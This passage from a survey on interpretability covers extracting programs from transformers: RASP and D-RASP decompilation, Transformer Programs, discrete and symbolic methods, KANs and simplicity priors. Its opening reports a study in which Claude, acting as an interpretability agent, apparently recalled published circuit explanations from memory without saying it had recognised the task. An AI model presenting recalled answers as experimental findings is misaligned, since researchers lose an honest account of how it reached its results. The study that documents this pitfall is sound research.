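A language model may also recall a published explanation instead of working it out from experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on parts of language models that people had already explained. One of these parts completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude's explanations seemed competitive with the published ones. But when the researchers asked about this case without any experiments, Claude listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.

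To measure how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Claude's accuracy barely changed at first and fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise. Claude was therefore using the evidence, although memory may have helped at lower noise levels. The researchers also suggest a test that needs no published answer. It swaps the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and checks that the model's output hardly changes. By this measure, Claude's groupings of heads were better than random ones but on average worse than the experts'.

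Memory matters less in Hayes and colleagues' method, because a program scores high only if it predicts the real attention patterns. The risk is that Claude fails to propose the right program. In their example prompt, they named the model and the head and suggested looking for familiar patterns, such as attention to the previous token. If a head does something nobody has described, Claude may propose the nearest familiar program, and the only warning would be a moderate IoU.

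Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of recall by using circuits built from known programs and leaving out the famous "Mary and John" task. They also tried their agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly. Recall is harder to rule out there because the circuit came from a published study.

### Other languages for network components

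These descriptions can also be written in languages other than Python. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for describing features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to particular words or ideas. They based it on patterns they saw in thousands of features. An expression can match an exact string, any form of a word or any member of a category, and can require a context such as politics. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions in this language were about as accurate as its English ones and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two English methods. These descriptions aren't quite programs, because a language model still has to judge whether a phrase belongs to a category.

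*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a much narrower language of counters, on/off switches, threshold detectors and small state machines. The search covers every program in the chosen family, so it can prove that none of them fits a circuit, although a program of another kind still might. The paper also builds transformers in which a symbolic rule permanently replaces a head's usual way of choosing which tokens to attend to. In those heads, the rule is the actual attention mechanism rather than a hypothesis about it.

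## Can an ordinary transformer be translated into a short program?

Each program that Hayes and colleagues collected describes a single attention head. A program that explains how a transformer solves a whole task also has to show how the heads and MLPs work together.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. In every layer, the heads and then the MLP add their outputs to this list instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones produced. At the end, a matrix turns each position's list into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens.

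### A programming language shaped like a transformer

Finite automata are a natural way to describe recurrent networks. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed a small programming language called RASP as a counterpart for transformers.

A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with the input tokens and their positions, and it builds new sequences from them. Elementwise operations calculate something at each position separately, such as adding 1 to every number. To move information between positions, a program needs two operations. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it, or simply copies the value if there is only one. This program reverses its input:

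```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the positions are 0, 1 and 2, and "length - indices - 1" gives 2, 1 and 0. The first line therefore pairs position 0 with position 2, position 1 with itself, and position 2 with position 0. The second line fetches the letters from the paired positions, which gives "yeh".

In RASP, selecting and aggregating correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to MLPs. Even finding the length of the input takes a head and an MLP. The head averages a sequence with a 1 at the first position and 0s elsewhere, which gives 1/length, and the MLP inverts the result. RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

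Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They then trained a two-layer transformer on both the right answers and the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention closely resembled the program's. So a transformer can learn a supplied RASP program, but the experiment doesn't show what a transformer learns when trained only on the answers.

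### Training a second network to read the weights

Compilers can turn RASP programs into transformer weights, which makes it easy to produce examples for training a network to do the reverse. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a network to write each program from its weights. On 1,000 new examples, the network reproduced 26% of the programs exactly. The figure rises to 73% if it includes programs that were written differently but did the same thing.

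These results may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while training produces dense weights with no obvious order. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen add that even their short RASP programs can take a person several minutes to understand.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) taught a language model to predict the output of tiny trained transformers, with about 2,000 parameters, from their weights and an input. When the language model had to simulate an MLP in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%, the same as a shortcut that ignores the MLP's weights. It reached 99% when ordinary code handled the non-linear steps and the language model only multiplied by the weights. Ordinary code can already do that multiplication too,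 and the method predicts the transformer's output without producing a program.

Language models without special training can misread weights in other ways. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers and no tools. For one classifier, trained on a well-known set of photographs, Claude correctly sorted the outputs into vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, because it relied on the dataset's usual order.

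### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the transformer as a very long program that does exactly the same thing, then remove as much of the program as they can. This means they don't have to guess a program from the weights.

Their language, D-RASP, replaces RASP's yes/no marks with numerical scores, as in a real attention head. If position i is gathering information and s is a position it can draw on, a selector gives the pair a score

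α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

where q and k are variables, such as the token or the position, and A is a matrix. Aggregating adds up the scores from one or more selectors, turns them into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average. A further operation, "project", turns a variable into logits.

The rewriting works because a transformer adds its information together. In the first layer, the list at position i is E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ. Here tᵢ has a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 elsewhere, pᵢ does the same for the position, and E and P are learned matrices. A head uses two more matrices, Q and K, to compute its score:

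(E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tₛ + P·pₛ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a selector:

| What the selector uses at position i | What it uses at position s | Matrix A | Example of a rule it could express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | EᵀQᵀKE | look for the same token |
| Token | Position | EᵀQᵀKP | from a separator, look at early positions |
| Position | Token | PᵀQᵀKE | from late positions, look for a start marker |
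| Position | Position | PᵀQᵀKP | look at the previous position |

These matrices are much easier to read than Q and K because their rows and columns stand for tokens and positions. The head's output also splits into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions.

Layer normalisation makes the translation harder. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the list's standard deviation, which varies between inputs. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant, which makes the whole step linear. They prove that the translation is exact for any GPT-2-style transformer in which this replacement changes nothing, though in practice they accept small changes.

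### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program grows very quickly with depth. Each head makes a new version of every variable it receives, and the next layer needs a selector for every pair of variables. When Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions, one for each input, the number of variables doubles again. For a transformer with four heads in each layer, their formula gives:

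| Layer | Variables entering the layer | Selectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 |

With the remaining operations, a one-layer network of this kind takes 56 lines and a four-layer network takes 16,201,616.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues test which parts affect the output. They give each connection in the network a gate that, when closed, replaces the information passing through it with a constant. Training adjusts the gates and constants to close as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original network's. The method first removes connections between whole heads and MLPs, since each such connection stands for many lines of the program. It then expands only the connections that remain, so it never has to write out all sixteen million lines.

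A stronger penalty on open gates gives a shorter but usually less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many penalties and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position where the network has to give an answer.

For networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs both shrank to three lines. The first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives the share of each character. The second uses these shares as logits, and the third turns the logits into a prediction, which is the character with the largest share.

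The last stage replaces the remaining learned matrices and MLPs, where possible, with primitives from a small library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. Where it fails, the method simplifies the matrices by pushing their entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result. The replacements can also make a program less faithful. In one program for three interleaved majority votes, they lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80%, well below the threshold it had previously passed.

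### A program that copies and a program that counts brackets

One network learned to copy a list in which no token appears twice. With some special rules for markers left out, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(a2)
logits2 = constant favouring the end marker
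prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines label each position with the token before it. In the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the label at 23 is 14 and the label at 6 is 23. The next two lines look for a position whose label equals the current token and fetch the token there. If the program has just written 14, it finds the label 14 at 23 and writes 23 next. A special rule makes it begin with the first token after the separator. The constant makes it stop when nothing is left to copy.

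Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, by hand in language models and had suggested that transformers use it for this task. Huang and colleagues obtained the complete program automatically, with a match accuracy of 94%. The program also shows why the tokens must be unique. If 14 appeared twice, two positions would have the label 14, and the program would mix the tokens at those positions.

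Another network learned strings of brackets nested up to four deep. At each position, it had to give every symbol that could legally come next. The program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(new_a1)
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

With no selectors, the first line averages all the tokens so far. This gives only shares, but each string has exactly one start marker, so its share can serve as a unit of measurement. The share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones, divided by the share of the start marker, is the nesting depth:

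| String so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | opening or closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | closing |
| ( ) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | opening or end |

The second line applies the rules in the last column. No primitive matched it, so it is still an MLP. Huang and colleagues worked out its rules by looking at its outputs for a range of inputs. The method found automatically that the network counts brackets, but people had to find the thresholds.

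This program's match accuracy was 99%, but all the test strings were valid, so we don't know whether the program and the network still agree after a misplaced bracket. In Da Silva and Yovine's work on transformers, a two-rule bracket grammar also looked right until they tried unbalanced strings.

### Short programs and longer inputs

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers achieve length generalisation on tasks that have a short RASP program. Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training. The conjecture is plausible because the same RASP program applies to inputs of any length, but nobody had shown that trained transformers use such programs. Huang and colleagues wanted to test the idea.

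They trained small transformers, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they chose the network that generalised best:

| Kind of task | Networks that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Networks that didn't generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

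Some of the successes with formal languages are trivial. The program for strings made up entirely of 1s is a constant, and two others just look up the current symbol in a table. None of these three uses attention.

Two networks that learned to count from one number to another differed only in their learning rates. Both had one layer and four heads, and both were perfect on the lengths used in training. Huang and colleagues could decompile the one that got 95% of the longest inputs right, but not the one that got none of them right. Neither the task nor the size of the network can explain this difference.

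The link is weaker when the same network is trained from different random starting weights. Huang and colleagues did this ten times for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On five tasks, the number of networks that could be decompiled equalled the number that generalised. On the task of copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, none of the ten reached 90% on the longest inputs, yet two could still be decompiled. So networks that generalise tend to be the ones that can be translated into short programs, but a network can do either without the other.

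The programs were fairly stable. All ten networks for the most frequent character gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections. But training can change a network's program with almost no change in accuracy. For example, one network copied by adding the results of two separate matches partway through training, but by the end it used an MLP to combine three tokens first.

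### What does a failure mean?

Huang and colleagues argue that networks which don't generalise probably rely on complicated shortcuts, so there is no short program to find. On this view, decompilation fails because of how the network works. The alternative is that a short program exists, but the method can't find it or D-RASP can't express it.

There is some good evidence for their view. Even when they left layer normalisation alone, they usually couldn't remove many connections from the networks that had failed. Theory also predicted one of the failures, because the task requires a network to remember the most recent of certain symbols, and a closely related version of RASP can't express that. However, this network scored 100% at every length tested, so it generalised on these tests without the kind of program that is supposed to explain generalisation. Huang and colleagues suggest that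 the tests may have been too easy.

The other failures on formal languages are harder to explain this way. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for those nested up to 3 deep, although that network was also perfect at every length. The four-line program above would solve this task if its limit were 3 instead of 4. The method also failed on the language of strings that never contain 000. A program for this language needs only the current symbol and the one before it, and D-RASP can easily fetch both.

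These failures came from layer normalisation. When Huang and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant, the networks no longer gave the same answers. The network in the depth-3 case has one layer and one head, and by their formula its complete translation has at most 20 lines before any pruning, so length wasn't the problem. Two of the other networks that generalised but couldn't be decompiled are equally small. If D-RASP included normalisation as an operation, all three would have short programs, although someone would still have to interpret the matrices and MLPs in them.

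Huang and colleagues took six networks that failed to generalise to longer inputs but were almost perfect on the training lengths, and tried to extract programs that matched them only at those lengths. This worked for three. Those three have a simple enough procedure for the inputs they can handle, and the method had first failed because its programs also had to match the networks' mistakes on longer inputs. For the other three, linearising normalisation still prevented a match.

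Several experiments could help decide between the two explanations. The easiest would be to train more networks on depth-3 brackets from different starting weights, since the repeated training runs covered only the algorithmic tasks. If most of them gave the bracket-counting program, the original failure would look like a chance result of one training run. Researchers could also test the original network with interchange interventions. If it counts brackets, replacing its average of the tokens so far with the average from another string should change which symbols it allows next. A version of D-RASP that keeps normalisation would test the method. If the larger failed networks still had no short program in that language, Huang and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

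### Could it work for a language model?

Huang and colleagues haven't tried their method on language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because it has to learn grammar, facts and many other things. But the model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads in real language models suggest this, since they do much the same thing as the extracted copying program.

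Normalisation may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Baroni and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that further training can make language models use linear normalisation with little loss of performance. But a program extracted after this training would describe the retrained model, which might not compute everything the same way as the original. The method would also need to handle other ways of encoding position, because most modern language models don't use GPT-2's.

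Size is a more serious problem. GPT-2-small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but the lines that remain could still be very hard to read. The tasks in these experiments used at most about 150 different tokens, and a person can spot a diagonal in a 150 × 150 matrix. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a single selector that compares tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries.

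## What changes when a network is trained so that its program can be read off?

Huang and colleagues applied their method to transformers trained in the ordinary way, and layer normalisation alone made it fail on several very small ones. The alternative is to restrict the architecture before training so that any trained network corresponds to a readable program. Researchers then don't have to guess which internal state represents which variable. But the network may be worse at its task, and its program may tell us little about networks without these restrictions.

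### Giving every variable its own place

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer whose program can be read off after training. Each attention head and MLP writes its output to its own slot, which works like a named variable in code, instead of adding it to a shared list of numbers. Most variables hold one of a fixed set of values, such as a token or a position.

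Each attention head learns which variable to match from, which to match against and which to copy. It also learns a table that maps each value of the first variable to the single value to look for in the second. The head copies from the nearest position that matches, or from the first position if none does. Some heads count the matches instead of copying. An MLP reads only two variables, so a computer can build a lookup table of its output for every pair of values. Finally, the variables add to or subtract from the score of each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

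One network learned to continue strings such as a1b2b2a, where the answer is 1 because a 1 followed the earlier a. It made no mistakes on the test strings. Its two attention heads formed an induction head, the mechanism in Huang and colleagues' copying program.

Gradient descent can't adjust such choices directly, because it works in small steps and there is nothing halfway between reading one variable and reading another. Instead, the network learns a probability for each option. During training it uses a random blend of the options, and a setting called the temperature controls how even the blend is. As the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01, each blend approaches a single choice. Software then keeps the most probable option for each choice and converts the network to Python. The code performs the same steps as this final network, so its variables match the network's internal states.

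### Long programs and hidden mistakes

Friedman and colleagues tried seven tasks, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, later trained 2,160 networks on these tasks and two kinds of addition. They also counted how often the whole answer was right. The first two columns of figures below come from the original experiments and the last from the later ones, before any changes to the training examples:

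| Task | Correct tokens | Lines of Python | Completely correct answers, later networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 | 100% |
| Count how many tokens are equally common | 98.4% | 423 | 97.5% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 713 | 99.8% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 | 100% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 | 16.5% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% | 892 | 98.6% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% | 733 | 95.8% |

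The programs are this long even after automatic shortening, although the counts include some library code. Reversing a string takes two lines of RASP. Friedman and colleagues examined a shorter sorting program, of about 300 lines, and found that it relied on rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the first places of the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones. That helps with short lists of a few different values, but it isn't a general way to sort.

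Accuracy per token can be very misleading. Before Lee and colleagues changed the training, their best ranking program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers, and their best addition program got 75% of tokens and 3% of complete answers. With new training examples and larger networks, accuracy on complete answers rose to 58% for ranking and 76% for addition. However, they measured the ranking figure before making the network's choices fully discrete.

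One program for counting tokens was right on every test example but output six when the input was seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted seven correctly, but seven wasn't among its possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

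This is a good use of readable code, but it worked because the relevant part of the program was short. The ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have over 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. The researchers could trace the cause of particular wrong answers, but they couldn't recover the ranking algorithm. Formal checking also slowed sharply as inputs got longer. For one task, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of length seven, and it hadn't finished length eight after eight hours.

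### What the restrictions cost

Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the seven tasks. The gap was more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had 16 different tokens and inputs up to 16 tokens long.

The results on real text look better. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 out of 100 at finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer of similar size. On four text classification tasks, it was at most three points behind. But just counting words came within about two points of the ordinary transformer on three of the four, so these tasks are a weak test of how much the restrictions hurt performance.

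The hypothesis space often contains a better program than the one training finds. In Friedman and colleagues' experiments on the larger version of the reversal task, a two-layer network trained from random weights got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the heads' choices and the choice of what the MLP reads by hand to match a correct program, and trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two runs and 81% in a third. When training also had to choose which variables the second head reads, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. One wrong choice can make all the others useless, so gradient descent gets very little signal.

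A network can also learn a good solution and lose it as its choices become discrete. Partway through training on addition, one of Lee and colleagues' networks got 90.5% of answers right while it was still blending options, but the program extracted from it then got only 14%. With further training the network adapted to making single choices, but its final accuracy was only 56%.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) avoided much of this difficulty in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* by training discrete networks on every step of a known algorithm. The networks were trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and made no mistakes on graphs with up to 1,600. The researchers could also prove that the networks were correct for any input. This is strong evidence that discrete states help networks generalise, but the method requires knowing the algorithm in advance.

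### Separating copying from arithmetic

Transformer Programs work with categories and whole-number counts, so they are a poor fit for tasks with decimals. *Weights to Code* adapts the design into the Discrete Transformer, where every variable is a single number, which can be a decimal. Only the choices of which variables to read and which positions to attend to become discrete. Attention heads copy numbers unchanged from one position to another. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, each taking two numbers and returning one. The output is a weighted sum of the variables.

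This separation lets each part have its own extraction method. For a head, software tests whether it always copies from a fixed number of positions back or copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For an MLP, PySR fits a formula to the recorded inputs and outputs. The software then works backwards from the output, ignores variables with tiny weights and assembles the code. The PySR formulas are approximations, unlike the Python code of a Transformer Program.

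One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code is:

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying this out gives approximately x + p − 2xp, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The code is short, but few people would recognise the rule without simplifying the code first.

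The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. The 24 tasks included only three that MIPS had failed, so the comparison leaves out most of the hard ones. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with decimals, such as a moving average, that MIPS can't represent.

The Discrete Transformer's tasks were also easier in one respect. MIPS's networks had to keep a running total in their hidden state, whereas the Discrete Transformer can read the last total from its earlier outputs. Its program adds that total to the number nine positions back, which is the next input only because every list has ten numbers. Binary addition is harder because the carry never appears in the output. On that task, the Discrete Transformer's program was right 99% of the time, while MIPS's was perfect.

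The researchers also varied the size of the network on three tasks, with three training runs for each size. The table gives the length of the extracted program in lines, and "none" means that no run produced a valid one:

| Layers | Heads per layer | MLPs per layer | Sum of last two numbers | Motion of a spring | Whether last two bits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | none | none | none |
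| 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | none | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 28 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 123 | 115 | 102 |

The failures make sense because each network lacked a part its task required. Without a head, a network can't fetch an earlier number. The spring's next position depends on two numbers from elsewhere in the sequence, so predicting it needs two heads. Comparing bits requires multiplication, which needs an MLP. Every larger network tested gave a valid program in all three runs, but the extra parts often duplicated each other and made the code longer. A mild penalty on the output weights removed most of this duplication. In a network with four layers, four heads and four MLPs, it shortened the program for adding two numbers from 78 lines to 22.

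### Searching for the program without a transformer

A program in a transformer-like language can also be found without training a transformer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. To check brackets, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks any position where more have closed than opened. It accepts the string if there are no marks and the final counts are equal. In "())(", the final counts are equal, but the third position is marked, so the program rejects the string.

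The search changes one rule at a time. It keeps any change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, which helps it escape dead ends. It accepts worse changes less often as it goes on, apart from occasional resets. The penalty is 1,000 points for each misclassified example and 100 for each symbol in the program, so a program with one mistake scores better than a correct one that is more than ten symbols longer. For 13 of 18 languages, the search found programs that were perfect on all training and test strings. For the language of strings that contain at least one a, it reached only 93% accuracy, although a single comparison is enough to recognize such strings.

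Jiang and colleagues also check programs by translating them into Lustre, a language engineers use for control systems, which has good verification tools. Given two C-RASP programs, the checker tries to prove that they agree on strings of every length or finds a string on which they differ, which the search can use as a new example. Starting from a known correct program for each of the 18 languages, the search and checker together found an equivalent program and proved the equivalence for 15 languages within the time limit. No checker can decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

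A proof for strings of all lengths is far stronger than a test score, but it compares two programs and involves no trained network. If the labelled strings came from a network instead of a known language, the search would become an extraction method. The checker still couldn't prove that the extracted program matches the network.

### Networks made of curves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which aim for readable formulas instead of readable code. Where an ordinary MLP has adjustable weights and fixed functions, a KAN has an adjustable curve on every connection and only adds at the nodes. This is enough even for multiplication, since

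xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

uses only sums and functions of one variable. After training, the user removes unimportant connections and replaces each remaining curve with a named function that fits it, such as a square or a sine. Each curve has one input, so people can plot it, and the fitting is much easier than a search for the whole formula.

The method has had some success in physics. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports in a 2026 comparison that a KAN recovered a known formula for particle masses with an error of 1.1 MeV. PySR missed the formula and had an error of 3.2 MeV, but its error fell to 0.7 MeV with guidance from physics.

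Liu, Wang and colleagues found KANs more accurate than MLPs on small scientific problems. But when *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared the two with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation, KANs were better only at representing formulas, and MLPs were generally better at image, language and audio tasks. Most of the KANs' advantage came from the type of curve they use, and MLPs with the same curves did as well or better.

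KANs aren't guaranteed to be readable either. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, warn that a KAN can predict well even when simple formulas don't approximate its curves. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) found that replacing the curves with formulas was slow and lowered accuracy. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) describes KANs as harder to read than decision trees or linear regression.

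### Does the program describe any other network?

The main objection to all these methods is that the program explains only a network trained to be readable. An ordinary network trained on the same task may compute the answer differently, as "The Clock and the Pizza" showed.

Two experiments in *Weights to Code* support the objection. Networks trained to find the larger of two numbers usually computed it arithmetically as p + max(0, x − p). When the researchers removed the MLPs, the network used a head that selects and copies the larger number. In the spring experiment, they hid the two most recent outputs, and the network found an equivalent rule that uses older ones. The architecture determined which algorithm the network learned, so the algorithm is weak evidence about a network with a different architecture.

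One reply is to use the readable network instead of the ordinary one. This works if the readable network is accurate enough and people can understand it, as with the repaired counting programs. The ranking programs meet neither condition. All the networks discussed so far in this section are also tiny compared with modern language models.

A milder restriction, training language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, works at a somewhat larger scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that the parts of these models needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar language performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that matter most, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models. These findings describe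 parts of a model rather than its complete program. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), greater sparsity lowers performance, training takes much more computation, and keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

The other reply is that a constrained, readable network could provide guesses about the algorithm an ordinary network uses. Such guesses usually come from a person, and they would still have to be tested in the ordinary network. For example, the two methods for finding the larger number should give different results when an internal value from one input is swapped into the computation for another. Suppose p = 5 and x = 8 in the base input, and p = 1 and x = 2 in the source. If the network uses the arithmetic method, it should have an internal state for max(0, x − p), which is 3 in the base and 1 in the source. Replacing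 the base's value with the source's should change the output from 8 to 5 + 1 = 6, a number that appears in neither input. A network that only selects and copies has no such state.

Researchers can train a readable, weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, together with "bridges" that convert the internal states of each into those of the other. The training requires mixtures of layers from both models to keep predicting text well. This ties the sparse model to a particular ordinary one much more closely than a shared task does, but good predictions from the mixtures don't prove that the two models use the same algorithm.

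## How do primitives, languages and simplicity priors decide what is found?

The Discrete Transformer found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic when it had MLPs, and by copying when it didn't. A program search similarly depends on its primitives, the basic operations it can use without building them from others. They determine which programs the search can return and how long each program is, which matters because most search methods reward short programs.

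### The price of an extra symbol

A common way to rank candidates is to give each one a score and pick the lowest:

score = misfit + λ × length

The misfit measures how far the candidate's outputs are from the network's, and λ is the price of an extra symbol. In one of their particle experiments, Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a message number in a network trained on an inverse-square force. Some of the formulas on their Pareto front show how much depends on λ:

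| Complexity | Formula, ignoring fitted constants | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.0888 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 |
| 18 | the same, with a separate weight for Δy | 0.0128 |
| 20 | the same, with a small correction to m₂ | 0.0125 |

For any λ between about 0.00015 and 0.0045, the formula with complexity 18 has the lowest score. Above that range the constant has the lowest score, so using a slightly larger λ would lead to the conclusion that this message number carries no information. The formulas with complexity 12, 14 and 16 do not have the lowest score at any λ, although each is the most accurate at its complexity.

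The score can also be read as a statement about probability. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the data, a program of L bits has a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ. By Bayes' rule, the most probable program afterwards is the one that minimises

L − log₂ P(data | program)

The second term is the misfit in bits, and λ is 1. If two programs fit equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is about 1,000 times more probable.

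Formulas in prefix notation, which puts each operation before its inputs ("a AND b" becomes "AND a b"), illustrate this prior. If we type symbols at random from an alphabet of k symbols until a formula is complete, the chance of typing a particular formula of n symbols is k⁻ⁿ, or 2⁻ᴸ, where L = n log₂ k. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, use the same conversion to bits because a larger alphabet would otherwise make programs look shorter than they are.

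### Why the choice of language matters

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem shows that for any two universal languages (languages that can each run any program written in the other), the two lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

The proof uses a numbered list of all languages and a universal language U. When U is given e zeros, a 1 and a program p, it runs p in language number e. An n-bit program in language e therefore becomes an (n + e + 1)-bit program in U. The added constant is e + 1 here, and in practice it is roughly the length of an interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, and says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

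Programs extracted from networks are usually short enough for the choice of language to greatly affect their measured complexity. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff recount, Kolmogorov expected in 1965 that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of that size hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, which was his example, but it can be larger than an entire formula of 20 or 100 bits.

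The constant has no upper limit, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this by changing a universal language so that one very short program stands for a long program of your choice. The new language is still universal, but the long program's output now counts as simple. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences.

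### Parity in two languages

The parity of four bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A search that can use only AND, OR, NOT and the variables a, b, c and d has seven symbols. If every symbol has the same description length, each takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

The most direct formula is the full disjunctive form, which lists every input that gives 1 and joins them with OR. Four of these eight inputs contain a single 1, and each takes ten symbols: four variables, three ANDs and three NOTs. The other four each contain three 1s and take eight symbols, since they need only one NOT. With seven ORs, the total is 40 + 32 + 7 = 79 symbols.

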